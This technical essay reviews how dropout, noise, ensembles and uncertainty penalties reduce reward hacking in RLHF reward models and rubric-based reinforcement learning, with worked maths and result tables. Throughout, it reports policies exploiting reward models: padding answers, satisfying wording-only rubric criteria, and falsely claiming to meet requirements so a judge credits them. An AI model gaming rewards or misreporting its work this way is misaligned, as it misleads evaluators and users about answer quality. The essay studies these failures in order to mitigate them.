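Ha and Schmidhuber's agent came closer to having noise in its own network, because they trained its controller with an evolution strategy that tested 64 random variations of its weights at a time. Qiu and colleagues credited a related method with less reward hacking in language models, but in the Doom simulator, Ha and Schmidhuber's agent still learned to stop the monsters from firing.

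## Dropout and noise inside the reward model

A reward model usually stays fixed while a policy trains against it, but randomness can still help in two ways. A developer can inject noise while the reward model learns from comparisons, hoping to leave fewer errors for the policy to exploit. Alternatively, the developer can use randomness to estimate how uncertain the finished model's score for each answer is, and lower the uncertain scores without changing the model itself.

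### Learning from pairs of answers

A developer usually builds a reward model by giving a language model a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score r. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the training loss for that pair is

−log σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the model gives A an 82 per cent chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.20. If people had chosen B instead, the loss would be 1.70.

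The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so the comparisons cannot determine the weight on a feature that is always the same in both answers. For example, if every answer in the training data cites exactly one source, the weight on the number of sources has no effect on the loss and could take any value. If that weight is large and positive, a policy can raise its score by citing ten sources.

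Dropout can shrink this arbitrary weight only if the two answers have separate masks. Suppose a linear last layer has a weight of 10 on a feature that equals 1 in both answers, with a keep probability of 0.5. Separate masks add independent noise to the two scores, which raises the variance of their difference by 200. Training then tends to shrink the weight to reduce this variance. If both answers share a mask, the noise cancels and the weight can stay at 10.

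This is a good reason to expect dropout to remove some exploitable errors. It does not apply to answer length, which differs in most pairs and often predicts which answer people prefer.

### InfoRM's noisy bottleneck

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) injects noise into an information bottleneck, a narrow layer near the end of the reward model.

1. The language model reads an answer and outputs a mean mᵢ and a spread sᵢ for each of up to 128 numbers.
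2. Training draws each number as zᵢ = mᵢ + sᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is standard Gaussian noise. The two answers in a pair get separate noise.
3. A small network converts these numbers into a score.
4. Training adds a charge to the pairwise loss for each answer. The charge is a constant c times the KL divergence between the distribution of the numbers and standard Gaussian noise.

For a single number, the KL divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²). A number that carries no information has m = 0 and s = 1, so its divergence is zero. Encoding a feature as +1 or −1 with a spread of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.82 per answer. At c = 0.1, the two answers in a pair together add 0.16 to the loss, so training keeps the feature only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that.

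The charge also stops the network from escaping the noise by enlarging its activations, because a mean of 100 would cost about 5,000.

Miao and colleagues wanted to remove only information irrelevant to human preferences, but the loss they could compute penalizes all information about the answer. A misleading feature therefore survives if it predicts the training labels well enough. They report that policies trained against InfoRM nevertheless wrote much shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model. The penalty may have reduced the reward model's reliance on length without eliminating it, or the policies may have exploited the reward less in general.

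They first tested InfoRM with proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that supplied the gold score. When they optimized a policy against a standard reward model, the proxy score rose but the gold score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. A KL penalty on the policy also helped with the standard model, but penalty strengths above 0.001 limited the gold score.

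*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. No gold score was available, so GPT-4 compared the policies' answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won minus the percentage it lost. The harmlessness prompts test how a model handles requests that could lead to harm.

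| Language model | Helpfulness, against standard | Helpfulness, against standard with KL penalty | Harmlessness, against standard | Harmlessness, against standard with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +44.6 | +54.5 | +56.0 | +6.5 |
| Mistral | +66.9 | +61.4 | +59.1 | +4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +57.7 | +47.4 | +63.8 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 | +20.4 | +51.0 | +62.7 | −2.2 |

InfoRM clearly beat the standard reward model when neither had a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, it did little better than a standard model with a KL penalty, and it did worse with two of the four language models. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some exploitation remained on these prompts.

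They reduced it with a second penalty, based on how unusual an answer is inside the bottleneck. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the original policy's answers there, but not reliably so inside a standard reward model. They measured how unusual an answer was with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the number of standard deviations between the answer and the average, allowing for correlations. A shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 2, but as 10 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1. Penalising this distance turned both losses into wins, by 6.8 points for Qwen 2.5 and 23.3 for Llama 3.

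Tests on ordinary comparisons would hardly have revealed InfoRM's advantage. With Llama 2, the standard model ranked 73.6 per cent of held-out helpfulness pairs correctly and InfoRM ranked 73.7 per cent. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons from other sources, the standard model scored 64.9 per cent and InfoRM 68.7 per cent. A reward model's accuracy on familiar data can therefore be a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation by a policy.

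These results are the best evidence here that a reward model trained with noise can be harder to exploit. But the standard models lacked the penalty on information and the narrow layer as well as the noise, so the results do not show how much the noise contributed. None of the competing reward models was a standard model with dropout. Dropout might also help less in this setting, because in the 2024 experiments Miao and colleagues trained on the preference comparisons only once to prevent overfitting.

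### Reading uncertainty from masks

A standard reward model returns a score without any indication of how reliable it is. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proposed using dropout to estimate a model's uncertainty. Applied to a reward model, the method leaves dropout on after training and scores the same answer many times, each time with a new mask. The average is the estimated score, and the standard deviation is the estimated uncertainty. The thinned networks that the masks produce are meant to represent the different models that the training data would allow.

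Suppose answer A has an average score of 3.0 and a spread of 1.5, while answer B has an average of 2.5 and a spread of 0.2. A ranks higher on the averages alone. If the developer subtracts the spread from each average, A scores 1.5 and B scores 2.3, so B ranks higher. B ranks higher whenever the developer subtracts more than about 0.38 times the spread.

If the scores follow bell curves and vary independently, A still beats B under about 63 per cent of pairs of masks, so ranking B higher does not mean that B is probably better. The penalty gives up some expected reward to avoid answers whose scores might be badly wrong. It is most useful when optimisation is pushing a policy towards such answers.

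The subtraction is essential because averaging over masks roughly reproduces the full network's score, and a policy trained on that average can exploit almost the same errors.

For a linear reward model, the earlier formula for the dropout penalty also gives the spread, which is

√((q/p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²).

This formula depends on the weights, the inputs and the drop rate, but not on the number of training examples. A weight learned from a million comparisons produces the same spread as an equal weight learned from ten. If one unit correctly contributes 3 points to a score, the spread at p = 0.5 is at least 3, so subtracting one spread cancels the whole contribution.

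Errors spread across many units have the opposite problem. If a false preference for long answers adds 0.01 through each of 1,000 units, it raises the score by 10 but adds only about 0.3 to the spread of scores across masks, assuming nothing else contributes to that spread. Comparing scores across masks would therefore largely miss such a redundant error, though it would reveal one that depends on a few units.

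### Combining several reward models

Developers can measure uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models separately and comparing their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) tests three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Developers could apply the same rules to scores from different dropout masks.

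Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules approximate or are extreme cases of one formula,

−b log(average of e^(−r/b)),

where r is each model's score and b sets the degree of caution. They derive it by imagining an adversary who can shift belief towards the lower scores but pays b times the KL divergence for doing so. A very large b gives the average, and a b close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2b.

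Suppose that eight of ten reward models give an answer 4 points and the other two give it 0. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | b = 1 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |
| Average minus variance/(2b) | 1.8 | −2.5 |
| Full formula | 1.5 | 0.4 |

At b = 0.25, the variance rule gives a score below that of any model in the ensemble, because the scores form two separate groups rather than a bell curve. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, the estimate's typical error is about 71 per cent. Using 100 masks would cut this to about 14 per cent and still need only one set of weights in memory.

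According to Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning in a paper subtitled *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, but found that models in an ensemble can share errors. They also found that taking the lowest score can work less well than averaging when the ensemble is small or its models are too alike.

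In their 2025 tests, Miao and colleagues compared each rule with InfoRM, so the rules can be compared indirectly. The table again shows InfoRM's wins minus its losses on helpfulness prompts, so a smaller number means the rule did better.

| Opponent | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 44.6 | 66.9 | 57.7 | 20.4 |
| Ensemble, average | 33.9 | 20.1 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
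| Ensemble, lowest score | 26.3 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 14.5 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 33.1 | 30.1 | 25.3 | 17.1 |

Every ensemble did better than a single standard reward model. The plain average was clearly the best rule with Mistral and Qwen 2.5, and the three rules were almost equal with Llama 3. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out errors specific to one model, and the more cautious rules gave no consistent gain. Averaging over dropout masks would not bring the same benefit, because the full network already approximates that average.

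The two uses of randomness can also work together. In the 2024 experiments, Miao and colleagues' ensemble of InfoRM models beat an ensemble of standard reward models in 48.7 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, lost in 15.6 per cent, and tied in the rest.

### Penalising uncertain answers

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for the same answer varied widely. Their method leaves the average score unchanged and multiplies the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its scores. The policy therefore incurs a small penalty for making an answer more likely if the reward models score it similarly, and a large one if their scores differ widely.

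They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty, all starting from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A larger reward model supplied the gold score. With the ordinary penalty, 29 per cent of the policies ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5 per cent with the new method. The average gold score hardly changed (0.31 against 0.34), so the method mainly made bad outcomes rarer.

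Banerjee and colleagues also tested two newer policies, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with large language models as judges. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell in all six tests, by 5 to 29 percentage points. These tests are less informative because a policy exploits errors that persist, and the errors here averaged zero. The judge gave a range of possible scores, training drew the reward at random from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The method was also given the exact variance of the errors.

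Staying closer to the starting model could explain part of the gain. For a range of 20 points, the variance is 33, so the new method makes the KL penalty 33 times stronger than the ordinary one. A fairer comparison would also have included a stronger ordinary penalty.

The proof that the method is safer relies on similar assumptions. It treats errors on different answers as independent and zero on average, so it does not cover a preference for long answers that inflates thousands of scores together.

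Other estimates need neither masks nor an ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measured how unfamiliar an answer looks to the reward model's last layer. If e is the list of activations that enter this layer, the uncertainty is

U = a √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where a is a constant and M summarises the activations for all the answers in the training data. Suppose one feature was present in 10,000 training answers, another in only 4, and the two never occurred together. With the usual small constant added to M (here 1), an answer that has only the common feature gets an uncertainty of 0.01a, and one that has only the rare feature gets 0.45a. Unlike the spread across masks, this estimate does depend on the amount of data. It could therefore catch the large weights on rare features that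 dropout hardly penalises.

Zhang and colleagues also object to penalising each answer separately, because the worst case for one answer may contradict the worst case for another. Suppose an unknown error in one weight could raise answer A's score by 1 and lower answer B's by 1, or do the opposite. Penalising the answers separately takes a point from both, but if a policy gives A and B equally often, the errors in their scores cancel out. Their method, AdvPO, therefore searches for the single set of last-layer weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, relative to some reference answers.

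The AdvPO paper reports that its uncertainty estimate tracked the gap between proxy and gold scores in a simulation, and that AdvPO reduced overoptimisation on dialogue and summarisation. The theory behind the estimate assumes an infinitely wide network, so the evidence for using the estimate on real reward models is mainly experimental.

A penalty based on U may not stop a policy from exploiting length. If the policy makes its answers ten times longer than usual, the activation that represents length might also grow tenfold, and both the false reward and U would grow with it. The penalty stops the policy only if it grows faster than the false reward. After thousands of training answers of varying length, U grows slowly as length increases, so the false reward could easily outgrow the penalty.

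Two more recent methods build uncertainty into the reward. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each answer, and subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when the model's estimates seem uncertain or the people who supplied the labels seem unsure. It reports 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in GridWorld, where an agent moves around a small grid, which is a much simpler setting than a language model choosing among countless possible answers.

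### When every mask agrees on the same error

All the thinned networks that dropout produces from one network share the same weights and training data. If the network learned from that data that longer answers are better, nearly every thinned network will have learned it too. The spread in their scores will be small, and subtracting it will leave the error almost unchanged.

Even separately trained models share errors, as Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve networks did. Suppose each reward model's error has a shared part and a private part, both with a variance of 1. Ten models will disagree with a standard deviation of about 1. A developer who assumes their errors are independent will expect the average to be off by about 0.32, but it will be off by about 1.05. With 100 models, the developer's estimate falls to 0.1 while the actual error stays at about 1.0.

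Predictions made under different dropout masks are likely to share more errors than those of separately trained models. Dropout training also reduces the spread across masks that the method measures, because the dropout penalty for a linear model with squared loss is the square of that spread. If the network reduces the spread by copying a false cue into many units, the error becomes harder to detect.

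Training a policy on the penalised score makes this worse, because training then favours errors on which the masks agree over errors on which they disagree. Suppose a false peak adds 5 points with a spread of 4, and a false preference for length adds 3 points with a spread of 0.1. Subtracting one spread leaves 1 point for the peak and 2.9 for length, so the policy moves from the first error to the second.

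A penalty can still be useful without catching every error. Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models disagreed, so at least some of their errors were not shared. Dropout may also reveal brittle errors, because training reduces the spread of scores across masks only for answers like those in the data. An unusual answer might activate a combination of units that training never made stable, and its score would then vary widely.

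Developers can also make the models in an ensemble less alike. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that did this by using different random seeds in pretraining or fine-tuning, or by penalizing similarity between small add-on modules. These methods should reduce errors that come from chance differences in training, but they are less likely to remove a preference that all the models learned from the same human comparisons.

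Hahami and colleagues argue that the uncertainty estimate must be calibrated, so that answers with higher uncertainty have larger errors. They point out that standard training discards useful information, because it gives a pair of answers the same label whether 51 or 99 per cent of people agree on it. They suggest recording how confident people are and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. This could help a reward model distinguish close decisions from clear ones, but if people consistently favour answers that are too long, training on their confidence will reinforce that error.

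## Dropping parts of the reward at random

A developer can also keep applying random masks while the policy trains, so that a different part of the reward counts at each step. Masking the hidden units of a network that rates images did not help, but masking the criteria of a written checklist gave better results, and the gold score fell less late in training.

### Masks in a network that rates images

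In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher on a reward network. They updated the generator's weights by passing the reward's gradient back through the generation process. One reward was an aesthetic classifier, which rates images from 1 to 10. With 45 animal names as prompts, the images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced very similar high-scoring images every time.

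Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety by adding dropout to the classifier. The images still lost their diversity, even at a drop rate of 0.95, which keeps about one unit in twenty. They showed this with sample images and did not report a measure of diversity or a gold score. They also tried rewarding differences between images in the same batch, but this lowered the aesthetic score.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) describes the failed drop rates as above 0.95 and offers a three-step proof that no rate would have worked.

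1. Suppose a policy can produce any distribution of images x for a prompt. Its average reward cannot exceed the highest reward of any single image, and it reaches that level only by always producing that image (or a mixture of images that tie for first place).
2. Now let a random mask u change the reward to r(x, u). The mask does not depend on the image, so the policy's average reward is the average over x of r̃(x), where r̃(x) is the average of r(x, u) over masks.
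3. For each image, r̃(x) is one fixed number. Training with random masks therefore has the same optimum as training on the fixed reward r̃, and step 1 applies to r̃ as well.

Suppose image A scores 12 under half of the masks and 0 under the other half, while image B always scores 5. A averages 6, so the best policy produces A every time. If A scores 4 with nothing dropped, the masks change the best image from B to A but don't make the policy's output more varied.

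Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean this loss of diversity. It is not the same as exploitation, because a perfectly accurate reward would also cause it if one image scored highest. The proof shows that masks cannot restore diversity at the optimum, but it does not show whether the highest-scoring image under r̃ is better or worse than the highest-scoring image without masks. The proof also describes unlimited training on the reward alone, whereas most training stops earlier, and a KL penalty changes the optimum.

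### Masks on the criteria of a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common joint injury. Some of the 16 criteria concern the answer's substance, such as whether it gives the peak age as 2 to 3 years. Others require the answer to contain the exact phrase "ligament laxity", or to use each of two synonyms at least twice. A policy can learn to satisfy these wording criteria without giving better answers.

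A policy can also exploit the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one policy trained on science rubrics increasingly claimed to meet the requirements without supplying the required content. After 600 training steps, a search for phrases typical of such claims flagged 75.2 per cent of its answers. When the same judge rescored the flagged answers with an instruction to ignore these claims, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

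Yang and colleagues' method removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step. For a prompt with K criteria, let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, let sₖ be 1 if the judge marks it as satisfied and 0 otherwise, and let mₖ be 1 if the mask keeps it and 0 if not. The reward is

Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ.

The mask always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still scores every criterion in one call, so the method adds no judge calls. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

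The policy learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, it generates a group of answers, 16 in these experiments. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

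All answers in a group share one mask, because rewards computed with different masks can't be compared. Suppose a rubric has eight equally weighted criteria and two answers both satisfy only the first four. If one answer's mask keeps the first four criteria and the other's keeps the last four, the answers score 1 and 0 despite being equally good. With a shared mask, they always get the same score.

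### How masks affect an answer's lead

An answer's lead is its weighted total minus the average total of its group. Let δₖ be the answer's mark on criterion k minus the group's average mark. If 4 of 16 answers satisfy the criterion, δₖ is 0.75 for those four and −0.25 for the rest. If all 16 satisfy it, δₖ is zero and the criterion has no effect on the update.

With nothing dropped, the lead is u = Σ wₖδₖ. With a mask, it is Σ mₖwₖδₖ. If each criterion is kept independently with probability p = 1 − q, then mₖ has a mean of p and a variance of pq, so the masked lead has

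- a mean of pu
- a variance of pq Σ wₖ²δₖ².

Masking shrinks the average lead by the same factor p for every answer, but the variance depends on how the lead is spread over the criteria. Suppose two answers each lead by 1 before masking and q = 0.5, so both masked leads average 0.5. If the first answer's lead rests on one criterion, its masked lead is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and the variance is 0.25 × 1² = 0.25. If the second answer's lead is spread evenly over ten criteria, the variance is 0.25 × 10 × 0.1² = 0.025, and the masked lead is between 0.3 and 0.7 about 89 per cent of the time.

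Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the policy more when it is learning to exploit a single criterion than when it is learning to give answers that are better in many ways. They compare this to how dropout discourages co-adaptation between units, but they call the argument "motivating intuition" rather than an established mechanism.

Variance across masks is an imperfect guide to exploitation because it depends on how many criteria the judge credits an answer with meeting, not on whether the answer meets them. An answer that falsely claims to meet every requirement might persuade the judge on ten criteria at once. Its lead would then vary as little as that of a much better answer, and the false claim would raise its reward under nearly every mask.

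### Gold scores late in training

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on medical rubrics, which averaged about 30 criteria per prompt, and the other on science rubrics, which averaged about 27. A low-cost judge, GPT-4o mini, supplied the reward.

Every 20 steps, the policies were tested on prompts with different rubrics. The medical test had 1,000 prompts from the hard part of HealthBench, with criteria written by physicians. The science test had 368 prompts from ResearchQA that did not appear in training. The cheap judge's marks gave the proxy score. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the same answers to give the gold score. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token, which is too much to use it on every answer during training.

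Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. The science score fell much more steeply, losing 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5 per cent by step 600. Drop rates of 0.3 and 0.5 reduced the science decline to 18.0 and 16.4 points, from slightly higher peaks, but did not prevent it.

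The table shows the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, after exploitation had begun.

| Task and model size | No dropout | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

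No run with dropout did worse than the run without it, and average rewards on the full training rubrics differed by at most 1.5 points. Dropout also lowered overclaiming, the share of criteria that the weaker judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects, in every row. At 8 billion parameters and q = 0.5, overclaiming fell from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent on medical prompts and from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent on science prompts.

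The results are weakest for the smallest medical policy. A drop rate of 0.5 did not improve its gold score, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores grew from 50.0 to 52.5 points. At a drop rate of 0.3, the gold score rose by 1.7 points, but the gap was still slightly larger than without dropout.

Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. In the only repeated condition, the medical policy with 4 billion parameters and a drop rate of 0.5 scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The difference between these two runs is as large as the biggest medical gain in the table, so the medical results could mostly be luck. The two gains of more than 6 points on science at 8 billion parameters are harder to attribute to luck, although Yang and colleagues did not repeat those runs.

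Results for different types of criteria at step 600 suggest that dropout mainly preserved substance. For the largest medical policy, the stronger judge accepted 31.3 per cent of criteria about the user's context without dropout and 44.0 per cent at q = 0.5. Acceptance of criteria about communication rose only from 35.4 to 35.9 per cent. On science, acceptance rose from 41.9 to 55.9 per cent for criteria requiring a comparison and by about 4 points for those requiring an example.

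The gold score can miss flaws in the rubric because both judges grade against the same lists of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two problems. A weak judge may mark criteria as met when stronger judges do not, or the rubric itself may favour answers that judges who do not see it consider worse overall. Comparing a weak judge with a stronger one detects the first problem, but can miss the second if the test rubrics have similar gaps to the training rubrics.

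### Drop rates, duplicate criteria and reweighting

Yang and colleagues tried five drop rates on the 8-billion-parameter medical policy. They also tried a method that reweights the criteria instead of dropping any. The table again gives averages over steps 400 to 600, except for the run with a drop rate of 0.6, which stopped early and is averaged over steps 400 to 540.

| Method | Gold score | Overclaiming |
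|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| q = 0.2 | 28.7% | 39.5% |
| q = 0.3 | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| q = 0.4 | 28.5% | 38.5% |
| q = 0.5 | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| q = 0.6 | 27.7% | 37.8% |
| Reweighting | 27.0% | 42.2% |

Overclaiming falls steadily as the drop rate rises to 0.5. The gold scores vary less regularly and span only 3.1 points, the same as the difference between the two repeated runs. At a drop rate of 0.6, a rubric of 30 criteria would have only 12 left, and the gold score falls below the score without dropout. Yang and colleagues attribute this failure to poor coverage, since the remaining criteria no longer describe a good answer.

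They also note that the variance factor pq peaks at q = 0.5, the best drop rate in the table, but they do not rely on this match. The match means little once GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the noise then matters only relative to the average lead. The variance divided by the square of the mean is proportional to q/p, which keeps rising, from 0.67 at a drop rate of 0.4 to 1 at 0.5 and 1.5 at 0.6.

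Duplicate criteria weaken the masks much as duplicate units weaken ordinary dropout. If three criteria measure the same thing, independent masks with q = 0.5 remove all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, a lead of 1 that came from ten copies of one criterion would have a variance of 0.025, the same as if the answer had ten separate merits.

Yang and colleagues therefore also tested block dropout, in which a mask keeps or drops each block of similar criteria as a whole. Before training, they converted the text of each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and put criteria with close lists in the same block. The ten copies would be in one block, and the variance would return to 0.25.

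On saved answers to eight science prompts, independent masks with a drop rate of 0.5 removed only about 20 per cent of the variation in reward between answers, because the remaining criteria often agreed with the dropped ones. Dropping criteria in blocks was estimated to raise this to about 30 per cent.

In training, block dropout gave a higher late gold score than independent dropout in all six combinations of task and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. It also reduced overclaiming by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The 2.8-point gain, for the medical policy with 4 billion parameters, comes from comparing the second run of each method. In the first runs, independent dropout scored higher, at 26.2 against 25.1. Averaged over both runs, the gain from block dropout is about 0.9 points. All six comparisons favour block dropout, which is some evidence that it helps, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

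The reweighting method comes from *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It gives more weight to criteria from which the current policy can still learn, judged by how much marks vary within a group of answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit these same criteria. The reweighted run had the lowest gold score and the most overclaiming in the table, although its best checkpoint, at 31.0 per cent, was almost as good as the best checkpoint without dropout.

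Yang and colleagues tested an approximation of the original method. The rubrics had no category labels, so the step that balances categories had no effect, and they left out the smoothing of weights over time. The result is weak evidence that reweighting does harm, because it comes from one run with a deficit of 1.2 points.

### Why masks could help without changing the average reward

The proof by Jena and colleagues seems to rule out any benefit from masking a rubric. Before standardisation, random masks multiply every answer's average lead by p, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The fixed reward r̃ is then the ordinary rubric score on a smaller scale, with the same errors.

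The dropout penalty is also missing here, because maximising the average reward does not penalise variance across masks. A reward that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise counts the same as one that is always 0.5. Any benefit must therefore come from the path training takes, or from GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Noise could affect the path by slowing some changes more than others. Adam, a common optimisation method, divides each update by the recent typical size of the gradient. If masks were the only source of noise, the lead resting on one criterion would have a mean of 0.5 and a typical size of 0.71, while the lead resting on ten would have the same mean and a typical size of 0.52. The policy would then move about a quarter more slowly towards the answer whose lead rests on one criterion. In practice, other sources of noise would make the difference smaller.

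Averaging over prompts weakens this effect further. Yang and colleagues are particularly concerned about generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that appear in many rubrics. If all 64 prompts in a batch included this criterion, it would still count toward the reward for about 32 of them at any given step, and usually for between 24 and 40. A template that satisfies the criterion would therefore earn a fairly steady reward despite the masks.

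The standard deviation could matter more. GRPO computes it from the masked rewards, so it changes with the mask, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result for the mean and variance applies only before this division. A small example shows what the division can do. Suppose that answers in a group differ on only two criteria, formatting with a weight of 3 and content with a weight of 1. A quarter of the answers satisfy both criteria, a quarter only formatting, a quarter only content and a quarter neither. With q = 0.5 and independent masks, satisfying each criterion raises an answer's advantage by these amounts:

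| Mask | Increase from formatting | Increase from content |
|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| Only formatting kept | 2 | 0 |
| Only content kept | 0 | 2 |
| Neither kept | 0 | 0 |
| Average over masks | 0.97 | 0.66 |

Dropout reduces the average weight of formatting from three times that of content to about 1.5 times, because when the mask drops formatting, the division enlarges the small differences in content. Unlike random noise, this shift does not cancel out over many prompts.

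The effect is large only when a few criteria account for most of the differences within a group. This may be common late in training, when the medical policies satisfied about 97 per cent of the full training rubrics by weight and few criteria still separated answers. But the shift favours criteria that contribute less to the differences, so it would also favour an exploited criterion with a low weight. Yang and colleagues did not report a run without division by the standard deviation. Such a run would help show whether this effect explains their results.

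This would also help reconcile the two papers' results. Clark and colleagues' method follows the gradient of the reward itself, without standardising rewards within a group, so their masks could not have shifted the balance in this way. Clark and colleagues also wanted varied images, whereas Yang and colleagues mainly measured gold scores.

Yang and colleagues did find more variety with dropout. They measured the policy's entropy, which is higher when its words are less predictable. Over steps 300 to 600, the largest model's entropy on science prompts averaged 0.295 without dropout, 0.347 with independent dropout and 0.356 with block dropout. This does not contradict the proof, because these policies had not reached an optimum and might have lost that variety with more training.

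### Slower exploitation or a better trade-off

If dropout only slowed training, a policy trained with it would eventually make the same mistakes. To check this, Yang and colleagues compared gold scores at the same level of overclaiming instead of at the same training step. Slower training alone would leave the gold score at each level unchanged, while a better trade-off would raise it.

At 40 per cent overclaiming, the largest medical policy had a gold score of 28.5 per cent without dropout and 31.3 per cent at q = 0.5. At 35 per cent overclaiming, the largest science policy scored 50.8 per cent without dropout and 52.5 per cent with it. This science gain is 1.7 points, compared with 7.0 points at the same training steps. Roughly three quarters of the 7.0-point gain therefore seems to come from slower exploitation, and the rest from a better trade-off between gold score and overclaiming.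 The medical gain is no smaller at matched overclaiming than at matched steps, but both medical gains are within the variation between runs.

Yang and colleagues also extended the 8-billion-parameter runs with q = 0 and q = 0.5 to two full passes through the training data. The policies with dropout kept higher gold scores and overclaimed less throughout the extension. After the first pass, the medical policy with dropout led by 0.2 to 2.5 points at every matched level of overclaiming, and the science policy led by 1.6 points on average. Dropout therefore did more than delay the decline by a few hundred steps. Each condition had only one run, so Yang and colleagues treat the matched comparison only as supporting evidence for a better trade-off between gold score and overclaiming.

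They consider the matched comparison informative only after the first pass, because until then each prompt has had only one mask. The main runs lasted 600 steps, or about 1.3 passes, so the first pass ended around step 460. The gold scores had peaked by about step 240 and then begun to separate. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from training on shorter rubrics, before any prompt had a second mask. A comparison with a fixed random half of each rubric would show whether changing the mask adds any benefit.

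A lower learning rate might also have slowed exploitation, but the paper does not compare this with dropout. Stopping early would have been more effective than dropout for a developer who could recognise the peak. Without dropout, the largest policies peaked at 31.2 per cent on medical prompts and 67.5 per cent on science. With q = 0.5, they averaged 30.1 and 57.4 per cent over steps 400 to 600. Finding the peak requires a gold score from the stronger judge, which is affordable for occasional checks. Rubric Dropout is most useful when a developer cannot run these checks or doesn't trust them.

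Randomly masking criteria also leaves the reward as a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the exploitation of medical rubrics to this sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important decision by satisfying many easy criteria. Masking preserves this incentive on average, because each criterion still contributes separately to the reward.

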